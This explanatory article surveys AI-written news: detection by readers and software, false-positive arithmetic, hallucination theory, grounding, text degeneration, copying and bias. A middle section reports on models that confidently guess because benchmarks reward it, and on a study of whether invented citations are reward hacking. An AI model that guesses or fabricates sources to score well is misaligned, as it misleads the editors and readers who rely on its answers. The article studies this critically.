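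Feedback also seems to help. In the Czech experiment, participants who learned the correct answer after each pair were right 65.1 per cent of the time, almost ten percentage points more than those who did not. They improved over only 17 pairs, far less practice than a professional editor gets.

It is less clear what kind of experience matters. In the Czech experiment, how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy. Russell's practised readers used models specifically for writing and editing, which may have made them more attentive to wording. But there were only five of them, and one had been chosen for a high score, so their results show what some people can do rather than how well a typical ChatGPT user would perform.

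### What detectors measure

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is by running it through a language model and recording the probability of each token. Models mostly generate high-probability tokens, whereas people more often choose an unexpected word, so low perplexity (high predictability) suggests that a machine wrote the text. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the detector GPTZero uses both perplexity and how much it varies across the text.

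Pangram and Originality.ai, two other commercial detectors, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine writing. They learn whatever differences help to separate the two, including ones that no reader would notice.

In an early Danish experiment, software distinguished real news articles from generated ones much more accurately than people did. Almasi and Schiønning (2023), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-3 for Synthetic Danish News Generation*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on 1,209 articles from the broadcaster TV2. They asked 120 Danes to judge real and generated articles of up to about 150 words. People were right 58.1 per cent of the time, and only 69 per cent of the time even when they were completely sure. A classifier based on BERT was right on 89 of the 96 test articles (92.7 per cent).

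The comparison favoured the software in two ways. The classifier had trained on 1,218 labelled articles, half of them written by the same fine-tuned GPT-3, while most participants had little or no experience with its writing. Almasi and Schiønning had also set the temperature to zero to reduce factual errors, which made the model overuse likely tokens. Readers did not notice this statistical pattern, but the classifier could detect it.

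More recently, Ozdemir (2026), in *From Perceptions to Evidence*, trained a similar classifier on Turkish news. The human articles were from 2021, and ChatGPT 5.2 rewrote them to produce the machine versions, keeping the facts and quotations unchanged. The classifier reached an F1 score of 97 per cent. Since both versions covered the same events at nearly the same length, it must have relied mostly on wording. But it had to recognise only one model following one prompt, which is easier than detecting any model or prompt a newspaper might use.

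### How often detectors are wrong

A detector scores each text and flags it as machine-written if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a human-written text that it flags, and a false negative is a machine-written text that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but usually increases false negatives.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages written by people before 2020 and on versions generated by four models from 2025. The table shows their results for the 300 news articles, which averaged about 460 words. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the four models.

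| Detector | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0–0.33% |
| Originality.ai | 0.26% | 0–1.03% |
| GPTZero | 1.00% | 0–1.67% |
| RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on GPT-2's output | 77.75% | 5.67–14.33% |

The commercial detectors did very well. The results may slightly overstate their accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to the value that worked best on these same texts. The sample was also small for measuring such rare errors. A detector that made no mistakes on 300 human articles could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 1 per cent.

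RoBERTa's result shows how badly an outdated detector can do, and products still differ widely. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts in a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, while some other detectors got every text wrong.

Tests from 2026 suggest that the best detectors have kept up with newer models. In June, Epoch AI tried three of them on 495 human passages, none of them news, and on 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from simple prompts. Pangram made no mistakes. GPTZero missed two machine passages, and Originality.ai missed one but flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction. The detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of another set, which Epoch AI had made harder to recognise.

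General-purpose language models have become good detectors too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave ten models a simple prompt and 36,427 documents from public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of the fully machine-written texts, as did Pangram. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, so the comparison warrants some caution.

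This ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Current models can still find differences between human and machine writing, but this does not show that people can.

### How many flagged articles are human?

The share of flagged articles that are human-written depends on how common machine writing is, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 articles, of which 1 per cent are machine-written, with a detector that catches 99 per cent of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written ones. These rates are close to GPTZero's on news. Even with a false positive rate of only 1 per cent, half of the flagged articles would be human-written, because the detector would flag 99 articles of each kind.

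- Of the 100 machine-written articles, the detector flags 99.
- Of the 9,900 human articles, it also flags 99.

People therefore wrote half of the 198 flagged articles, and accusing every flagged writer would produce 99 false accusations. If 20 per cent of all the articles were machine-written, people would have written only about 4 per cent of the flagged ones. If the machine-written share stayed at 1 per cent but the false positive rate were 0.1 per cent, people would have written about 9 per cent of them.

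In the Turkish study, Ozdemir ran the classifier on more than 3,500 articles from 2023 to 2026 and estimated that language models had rewritten or revised about 2.5 per cent of them. But the classifier's test results imply that it wrongly flags roughly 3 per cent of human articles, so false positives alone could account for the whole estimate.

### Articles by a person and a model

The calculation assumes that every article is written either by a human or by a machine. In practice, a reporter may ask a model to shorten a story or correct its grammar, or may rewrite a model's draft. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the detector labelled about 86 per cent of the opinion articles it flagged for AI use as mixed.

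Researchers disagree on how to label articles that combine human and machine work. Desai and colleagues count prose as AI-written if a model has edited it at all, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed only about 2 per cent of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the changes pass a threshold. Because the two definitions can give the same article different labels, Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of this part of their test. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the models they tested, judged the prose correctly in 81 per cent of texts with human ideas and AI prose, compared with 96.5 per cent of fully machine-written texts.

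Detectors also miss a lot of text that a model has rewritten. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. But it labelled between 26 and 45 per cent of the rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field. The rate also varied a lot with the version of the model used.

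Counting uncertain or mixed verdicts as AI would catch more of these texts, but it would also flag more human-written texts by mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted both mixed labels and low-confidence verdicts as AI.

People find it very hard to judge how much AI contributed to a text. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters classified texts as purely human, purely machine-written or one of three kinds of mixture. They were right 19 per cent of the time, while random guessing among the five categories would give 20 per cent.

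A yes-or-no verdict on whether a news article is machine-written also doesn't show who was responsible for the facts. Under the broadest definition, a reporter who has a model correct the grammar of a well-sourced story has published AI prose, and so has a website that posts a model's draft unread, even though only the website relied on the model for the facts.

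## Why does fluent machine-written news contain false statements?

GPT-3 could write a convincing account of an event it had no information about. Brown and colleagues gave it a title, a subtitle and three unrelated articles, and it produced an article of about 200 words with names, dates and quotations that suited the subject. No step checked whether these details were true. Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

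Hallucination has become much less common since 2020, but it still occurs in current models. Grounding, which means giving a model source material and requiring it to base its text on that material, greatly reduces invented facts. It is less effective at stopping a model from distorting a source or attributing a claim to the wrong one.

### Likely words instead of facts

A model learns what news reports usually contain by training on many of them, but this does not teach it how to find out what happened in a new case.

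A model given only the headline "Council Votes to Close Mill Road Library" will probably supply the result of the vote and the day, because reports of this kind usually include both. If the council voted 7-2 on a Monday, and the model gives "Monday" a probability of 25 per cent and "7-2" 10 per cent, it will get both right only 2.5 per cent of the time. The sentence will read equally well when it is wrong. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this, because the model then picks the most likely day, which may not be the right one.

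Example articles in the prompt can make false statements more likely. They show that a report on a council meeting should have a vote, a date and a quotation from somebody involved, but they contain no facts about the meeting being reported. A reporter who doesn't know the result of a vote can phone the town hall or leave the result out. GPT-3 could not check, and the news reports in its training text were mostly finished, with the details already filled in.

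### The United Methodist article

The article that readers in the GPT-3 test found hardest to identify as machine-written has many errors of this kind. Its human-written title was "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split", with the subtitle "Those who oppose gay marriage will form their own denomination". The table compares GPT-3's main claims with church records and news reports from January 2020, when leaders of the United Methodist Church announced a plan to divide it.

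| GPT-3's article | What happened |
|---|---|
| The church agreed to split after two days of debate. | Sixteen bishops and other leaders negotiated a proposal over several months. The church's General Conference still had to vote on it. |
| The annual General Conference strengthened the ban on gay clergy in May. | A special session did so in February 2019. The conference normally meets every four years. |
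| Opponents of the stricter rules would leave. | Supporters of the rules would leave. |
| The new church would be called the Christian Methodist denomination. | The proposal gave no name. Conservatives launched the Global Methodist Church in 2022. |
| About 10 per cent of members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. | That church already existed. In 1968 it merged with the Methodist Church to create the United Methodist Church. |
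| The church split in 2016 over transgender clergy, with its North Pacific and South Pacific conferences on opposite sides. | The church did not split in 2016 and has no regional conferences with those names. |

Not everything was wrong. The figure of 12.5 million members, for example, is close to the worldwide total at the time.

The 1968 error shows how a series of likely words can form a false statement. GPT-3's training text probably linked the United Methodists with 1968 and the Evangelical United Brethren many times, because a merger involving the Brethren founded the United Methodist Church that year. In an article about a split, GPT-3 used the same names and date but wrongly described the merger as an earlier split.

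GPT-3 also contradicted the subtitle in its prompt. In the article's first sentence, as in the subtitle, a conservative group forms the new denomination, but by the end of the paragraph the people leaving are those who opposed the stricter rules. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) points out that the article is also inconsistent about the number of splits. GPT-3 called the new split the second in the church's history, after one in 1968, and then described another in 2016.

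Several of the claims come with quotations from *The Washington Post*, which make the article look well sourced. GPT-3 could not have taken the quotations from the newspaper's report of the announcement, which appeared after OpenAI had collected the training text.

The error came partly from the human-written title. The church had not agreed to anything in January 2020, and its General Conference never adopted the proposal. GPT-3 repeated the title's claim of an agreement and added the two days of debate.

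### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that removing errors from the training text would not eliminate a model's false statements. Their theory covers base models such as GPT-3 and assumes that every statement in the training text is true. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and they published a later version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

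Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. Then, by an estimate that Alan Turing devised for a different purpose, about a fifth of any further mentions should concern people whose birthdays have not appeared at all. For those people, the model can only guess among 365 dates. If it gives dates as often as its training text does, it will be wrong about 20 per cent of the time.

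Their more general result compares writing with a simpler task, which is sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do this sorting if a program counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible false statements. The test consists half of true statements and half of false ones chosen at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

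error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

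An unknown birthday has one true date and 364 false ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the program classifies every date as false. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about all the true ones, so its error rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate in writing of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is also how often a random guess is wrong.

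A lot of news consists of facts like birthdays. Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as a source of details that may appear only once in the training text. The details of a new event are even harder to get right because they do not appear there at all.

The theory doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Hallucination also has causes other than one-off facts. Models invent references to books and articles, even though real publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

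### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can end up favouring models that guess.

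One proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining scores zero. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should decline. The break-even point is 75 per cent. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.2, so the model should answer.

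In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested this on 4,326 short factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The table shows the effect of this check, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
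|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by seven. Most people who wanted reliable information would accept that trade-off. But with the check, every one of these models would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

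When the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, and all four models scored higher in their checked versions. They still guessed too much. With a penalty of three or nine points, every unchecked model scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

### Is the scoring really to blame?

These results show that common tests penalise a useful safeguard, but they do not establish that the tests caused the guessing, because the researchers did not change how any model was trained.

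In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns of words and has no internal way to tell whether it has the facts, so better incentives could change its style but not remove this limitation. In their view, only an outside system that checks claims and blocks false ones can prevent hallucination.

They are right that a model cannot check the world by itself, but they go too far in arguing that it cannot withhold an answer. A model can produce "I don't know" like any other sequence of tokens, and the four models in the *Nature* experiment did so more often when mistakes carried a larger penalty. The evidence they give for a complete solution also comes from their own experiments, in which they checked answers against a structured store of facts, which would rarely include the day's news.

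*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, especially in larger models. This is direct evidence that rewards in training can reduce guessing, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores encouraged the guessing.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve versions of open models 900 questions about court cases and scientific and medical literature. Some versions were base models, and others had later training. The later training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in the models with later training but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

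Naboulsi had also predicted that later training would raise the rate most where inventing a citation was most tempting, but it did not. The models may simply have been following an instruction to give citations, even when they had none. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause models to invent citations is "possibly, but not proven". Either way, an editor who asks a model to add sources to a story without supplying any may get more false ones.

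*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two positions, arguing that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that tests and training that reward confidence increase it. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. The first part is enough to explain the false statements in GPT-3's Methodist article, because GPT-3 was a base model with no later training that could have rewarded it for sounding confident.

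### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of about 6,000 difficult factual questions. According to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Under this unusual definition, the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer.

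The September figures below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the October and November figures come from the firm's reports on Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting, and Google's ran at high.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
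| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

A model can have a rate of 50 per cent even when far fewer than half of its answers are false. The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54. Together with the rates in the table, these scores imply that Opus answered about 65 per cent of the questions correctly and 17 per cent wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59 per cent correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. Opus gave more right answers, but Carbon was much better at declining questions it could not answer correctly.

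A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was that of MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that guessed on only 1 per cent of the questions it did not get right.

Developers may use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2 per cent later that day. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51 per cent for the same model. The two organisations must have measured different things, so comparing rates requires checking what each one measures.

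None of these figures measures how often a news article contains a false statement. AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall when answering single questions without sources, whereas a reporter's notes might supply most of the facts in a story. An article also contains many claims. If each of 20 claims has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right only about two thirds of the time.

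### What grounding fixes

The effect of grounding depends on the kind of error, and the Methodist article contains all three main kinds:

- **Invented facts** have no basis in any source. The "Christian Methodist denomination" is one.
- **Distorted sources** are real material that the model has changed. The subtitle told GPT-3 who would leave, and GPT-3 reversed it.
- **Wrong attribution** credits a statement to someone who did not make it, as with the quotations from *The Washington Post*.

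Grounding helps most with invented facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on recent news for two weeks in February 2026. Each day they collected articles from six BBC services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model then wrote multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as a date or the number of prisoners transferred. The chatbots could search the web and answered 2,100 questions, mostly within 24 hours of the articles' publication.

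Four of the six chatbots were right more than 90 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6 per cent. GPT-5 scored 85.0 per cent, and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0 per cent. In a comparison with search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent. Random guessing among the five options would give 20 per cent, so the models could often work out a likely answer without the news, but search made them far more accurate.

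More than 70 per cent of the remaining errors came from the search, when the chatbots found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When they found the right source, they almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy was 79 per cent in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. An English page on the same subject might lack the detail in the Hindi report or give a different one.

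These results are probably better than a newsroom should expect, because the BBC's articles are easy to find online and a list of options helps a model that is unsure. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 or 17 per cent on average. Search can also fail to find anything, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess in that case.

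Mistakes in the question caused much more trouble. The researchers altered details in some questions to introduce a subtle false premise, as a user with an imperfect memory might. Models that had been right 88 to 96 per cent of the time now scored 19 to 70 per cent, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time. An editor's brief can contain the same kind of mistake. Newser's title, for example, wrongly stated that the Methodists had agreed to split. A model with search has at least some chance of detecting such a mistake.

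Distortion of a source is harder to prevent, because the model can have the right document and still change its meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3's summaries of BBC articles were often unfaithful even though it had the full text. Newer models are better at this. The chatbots' success once they had found the right source is also encouraging, but they only had to choose one detail from a list, which is much easier than condensing a whole report without changing who did what.

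*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), covered answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Twenty per cent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after his death.

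Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or wrong sources in 31 per cent of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with less than 25 per cent for each of the others.

The EBU and BBC results look much worse than those of the later study by Suzgun and colleagues, but the two do not conflict. The EBU and BBC study had journalists judge everything in an answer, including its sources and context, whereas the later study mainly counted how often a chatbot chose the right option. The EBU and BBC also tested older models, in mid-2025. Neither study asked the systems to write a news article, though the journalists' task is closer to what an editor would have to do with one.

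Search alone therefore does little to guarantee correct attribution, and it introduces the risk that an assistant will link to the wrong source. A reader may trust a true statement whose link leads to an unrelated page, or a false one whose link leads to a respected newspaper. To check a statement, the reader has to open the link and read the page.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A stricter kind of grounding records the source of each statement. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) presents Data2Story, a system in which several AI agents turn a dataset into an illustrated article. One agent searches the web for background, and another writes and runs code to calculate the statistics. Others choose the angle and build the page. A final agent, the Inspector, links each sentence or chart to the line of code or web address that supports it.

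As in template-based automation, the numbers come from the data. Data2Story calculates them by running code, which an editor can run again.

The researchers compared 18 Data2Story articles with human-written articles from *The Economist*, the visual journalism site *The Pudding* and a community data project called TidyTuesday, based on the same data. A separate AI system tried to trace every factual claim by rerunning the code or opening the source. It traced 93 per cent of the claims in the Data2Story articles and 25 per cent of those in the human-written ones.

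Lin and colleagues note that they measured whether a claim had a trail that someone could check, not whether it was true, so the comparison does not show that Data2Story was more accurate. Human articles rarely come with code, so the checking system had to work out how the reporter might have reached each figure, whereas it received the Inspector's full record for the Data2Story articles. A claim could also be traceable to a web page that was wrong. Fourteen of the 18 Data2Story articles cited the human-written article they were compared with, so the system was not always working from the data alone.

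Even so, traceable claims help against all three kinds of error. An invented fact has no evidence to link to, and an editor can compare a suspicious sentence with its source without having to search for the source. But the links only help if someone follows them. In a test with 53 readers, 66 per cent found the Inspector helpful, but 25 per cent found it distracting, mainly because some of the records were dense and complicated.

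Grounding also limits a story to what its sources contain. One of the human articles was about repair cafés, where volunteers mend broken household goods. Data2Story could work out from the data that the volunteers save knives far more often than printers. The reporter also explained that manufacturers make some products hard to repair by withholding parts and diagnostic tools. That explanation came from interviews, which were not in the dataset.

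## What other faults does the generated text have?

Apart from making false statements, GPT-3 tended to repeat itself, wander from its subject, copy existing text and reproduce stereotypes. Better methods of choosing tokens prevent the crudest repetition. Most of the evidence on copying and stereotypes concerns models from 2023 or earlier, so it is of little use for judging current ones. Instruction-tuned models also tend to give much the same answer each time they receive the same request, a fault that several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine.

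### Loops and nonsense

Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3's longer texts sometimes repeated a point, lost coherence, contradicted themselves or included a passage unrelated to the rest. For example, its article about Joaquin Phoenix repeats a quotation.

Generated text tends to loop when the model always chooses likely tokens, which is an obvious way to keep it on its subject. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave a version of GPT-2 the opening about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search to look for the most probable continuation. The model credited the discovery to researchers at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over.

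This happens because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones. After a few repetitions, the most likely continuation is another repetition, so a procedure that always picks the most likely token keeps repeating the phrase. Induction heads, which repeat earlier sequences, are a plausible cause.

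Drawing at random from the whole vocabulary avoids loops but sometimes picks very unlikely tokens. Given the same opening, GPT-2 described the unicorns as cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". One strange token also makes later ones worse, because the model has to continue from it.

### Nucleus sampling

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens but varies how many it keeps at each step. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen value, p. It then divides each kept token's probability by that total, so that the probabilities add to one, and draws a token.

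The table uses the invented headline from earlier, with p set at 90 per cent.

| Text so far | Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council votes to close | library | 50% | 52.6% |
| | school | 30% | 31.6% |
| | pool | 15% | 15.8% |
| | volcano | 5% | 0% |
| Council votes to close Mill | Road | 96% | 100% |
| | Street | 2% | 0% |
| | Lane | 1% | 0% |
| | volcano | 1% | 0% |

In the first case, "library" and "school" add up to only 80 per cent, so the procedure also keeps "pool", which brings the total to 95 per cent. In the second case, "Road" is enough by itself.

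A rule that always kept the top three tokens would also have removed the volcano from both lists. But it would have kept "Street" and "Lane", which would have put the library in the wrong place about 3 per cent of the time. A fixed limit can also be too strict with a real vocabulary, because hundreds of tokens may be reasonable at some points in a text.

Nucleus sampling did best in Holtzman and colleagues' combined test of quality and diversity. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why such methods work. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur at that point.

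None of this changes the model itself. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) points out that random sampling reduces duplicate tokens without fixing the problem in training that causes them. A rule about the next token also will not catch a model repeating an idea in different words.

### Errors that readers marked

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) counts these faults in news writing. The researchers gave GPT-3, Grover and two sizes of GPT-2 the first sentence of news articles from January 2020, and each model continued with a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. Ten trained workers then marked the problems in each paragraph, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The method, called Scarecrow, has ten categories of problems.

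The table gives the average number of marks in 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, generated with nucleus sampling at 96 per cent and a temperature of 1. Ten people read each paragraph, so several marks may concern the same fault.

| Category | Example | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an online search to verify | An unfamiliar expert's job title | 483 |
| Off the prompt | Dentist visits in a story about dogs | 167 |
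| Grammar and usage | "Emoticons" instead of "emotions" | 126 |
| Redundant | The same worry about poor service, twice | 115 |
| Technical jargon | "Photovoltaic" | 101 |
| Incoherent | A map drawn on cheese toast | 97 |
| Self-contradiction | Half of 500,000 followers given as 4,000 would be bad maths, but a plan to replace cardboard that cuts plastic instead belongs here | 61 |
| Against common sense | A dress made at a spa | 39 |
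| Wrong on a known fact | Justin Trudeau as Japan's prime minister | 14 |
| Bad maths | £1,000 converted to $18,868 | 9 |

Jargon and claims that need checking are not necessarily errors, and the human paragraphs had the most of both. About 70 per cent of the other marks fall into the four categories that match Brown and colleagues' description: off the prompt, redundant, incoherent and self-contradictory.

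Larger models made fewer errors in coherence, common sense and known facts, but GPT-3 strayed from the prompt about as much as the larger GPT-2 model. It also repeated itself about as often, and in longer stretches. GPT-2 tended to repeat a word or phrase, whereas GPT-3 kept rephrasing the same idea.

GPT-3's errors depended heavily on its settings. More randomness made it stray from the topic, and less made it repeat itself. A frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the token appears, reduced errors at every setting Dou and colleagues tried. At full strength and a temperature of 1, each earlier use divides a token's probability by about 2.7 before rescaling. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely token without the penalty, it did worse than the larger GPT-2, but when the penalty was added, workers marked about as few errors in its text as in human writing.

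That apparent tie was misleading. One of the researchers checked 160 of the marks and estimated that 48 per cent of those on GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9 per cent of those on human text. GPT-3 therefore made roughly five times as many real errors. The ratio is imprecise because it rests on one person's reading of ten marks per category, but the gap is large. Single paragraphs are also too short to show how well a model stays on topic over a whole article.

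Comparable counts for current models would be useful. Russell and colleagues tested practised readers in 2025 and found that they recognised machine-written articles mostly by their vocabulary and sentence structure, which suggests that obvious loops were no longer the main giveaway.

### Copying

A model can copy from the examples in its prompt or from its training text. When Clark and colleagues generated stories for their reader test, they discarded any that overlapped an example by more than 80 per cent, so readers never saw the most blatant copies. They discarded nine stories from GPT-2 and two from GPT-3, and kept 50 from each.

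Copying from training text is harder to find. In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) gave a version of GPT-3 two or three example stories and had it write new ones. Plagiarism software found little matching wording, with similarity scores of 3 and 4 per cent for two kinds of fiction and 14 per cent for news written from CNN headlines.

The researchers then searched the web for names and long phrases from ten of the news stories. Seven retold real events, and most details, such as names and prison sentences, matched the original reports. Only one of ten fictional stories had an identifiable source, a Wikipedia article. The samples are small, but they show that software that compares wording can miss a retold story.

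Some of this is desirable for news, because a story under a real headline should match what happened. The CNN headlines came from a collection published in 2015, so GPT-3's training data probably included reports of the same events. The data included no such reports of the Methodist announcement in 2020, and GPT-3 invented the details. An editor who reads only the finished text cannot easily tell recalled details from invented ones, and the model does not credit the reporters whose work it draws on.

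Researchers still guard against copying from examples. The prompt in *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) asks a model to imitate an author from several excerpts and includes the rule "Do not quote any excerpt verbatim". Such a rule cannot prevent a model from retelling something it learned in training.

### Stereotypes

A model trained to predict text learns which words tend to occur together, including prejudiced associations. Brown and colleagues tested for gender bias with openings such as "The detective was a", comparing the probabilities of male words like "man" and female words like "woman". The male words were more probable for 83 per cent of 388 occupations. The model leaned towards male words for bankers and sheriffs, and towards female words for nurses and receptionists.

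Some of this may reflect who does these jobs, but that cannot explain why the preference for male words grew when the researchers added "competent". They averaged the logarithm of the female-to-male probability ratio across occupations and got −1.11 for the plain openings and −2.14 for openings such as "The competent detective was a". If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the male words went from about three times as probable as the female words to more than eight times. With "incompetent", the average was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

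GPT-3 also associated Islam with violence. In texts it wrote about six religious groups, including atheists, the words "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with the others. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations were violent. When "Christians" replaced "Muslims", about 15 per cent were violent. GPT-3 completed an analogy about the word "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23 per cent of the time.

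The count of violent continuations is rough because it relied on a list of words and parts of words. The list includes "ax" and "shot", so it would count "tax" and an order for two shots of vodka as violent. But Abid and colleagues used the same list for every religion, so false matches are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

They also tried adding a positive sentence, such as "Muslims are hard-working", before the opening. The share of violent continuations fell to 46 per cent on average across 50 adjectives, and to 20 per cent with the best six. But after "Muslims are luxurious", for example, many continuations were about money. An editor could not use this method on a news story without changing its subject.

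Instruction tuning at first reduced the bias linking Muslims with violence, but the improvement did not last. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found few violent continuations and only a weak bias in InstructGPT. Violent continuations were several times more common when the prompt used names associated with a religion instead of naming the religion. ChatGPT, a later model, showed a much stronger bias with either kind of prompt.

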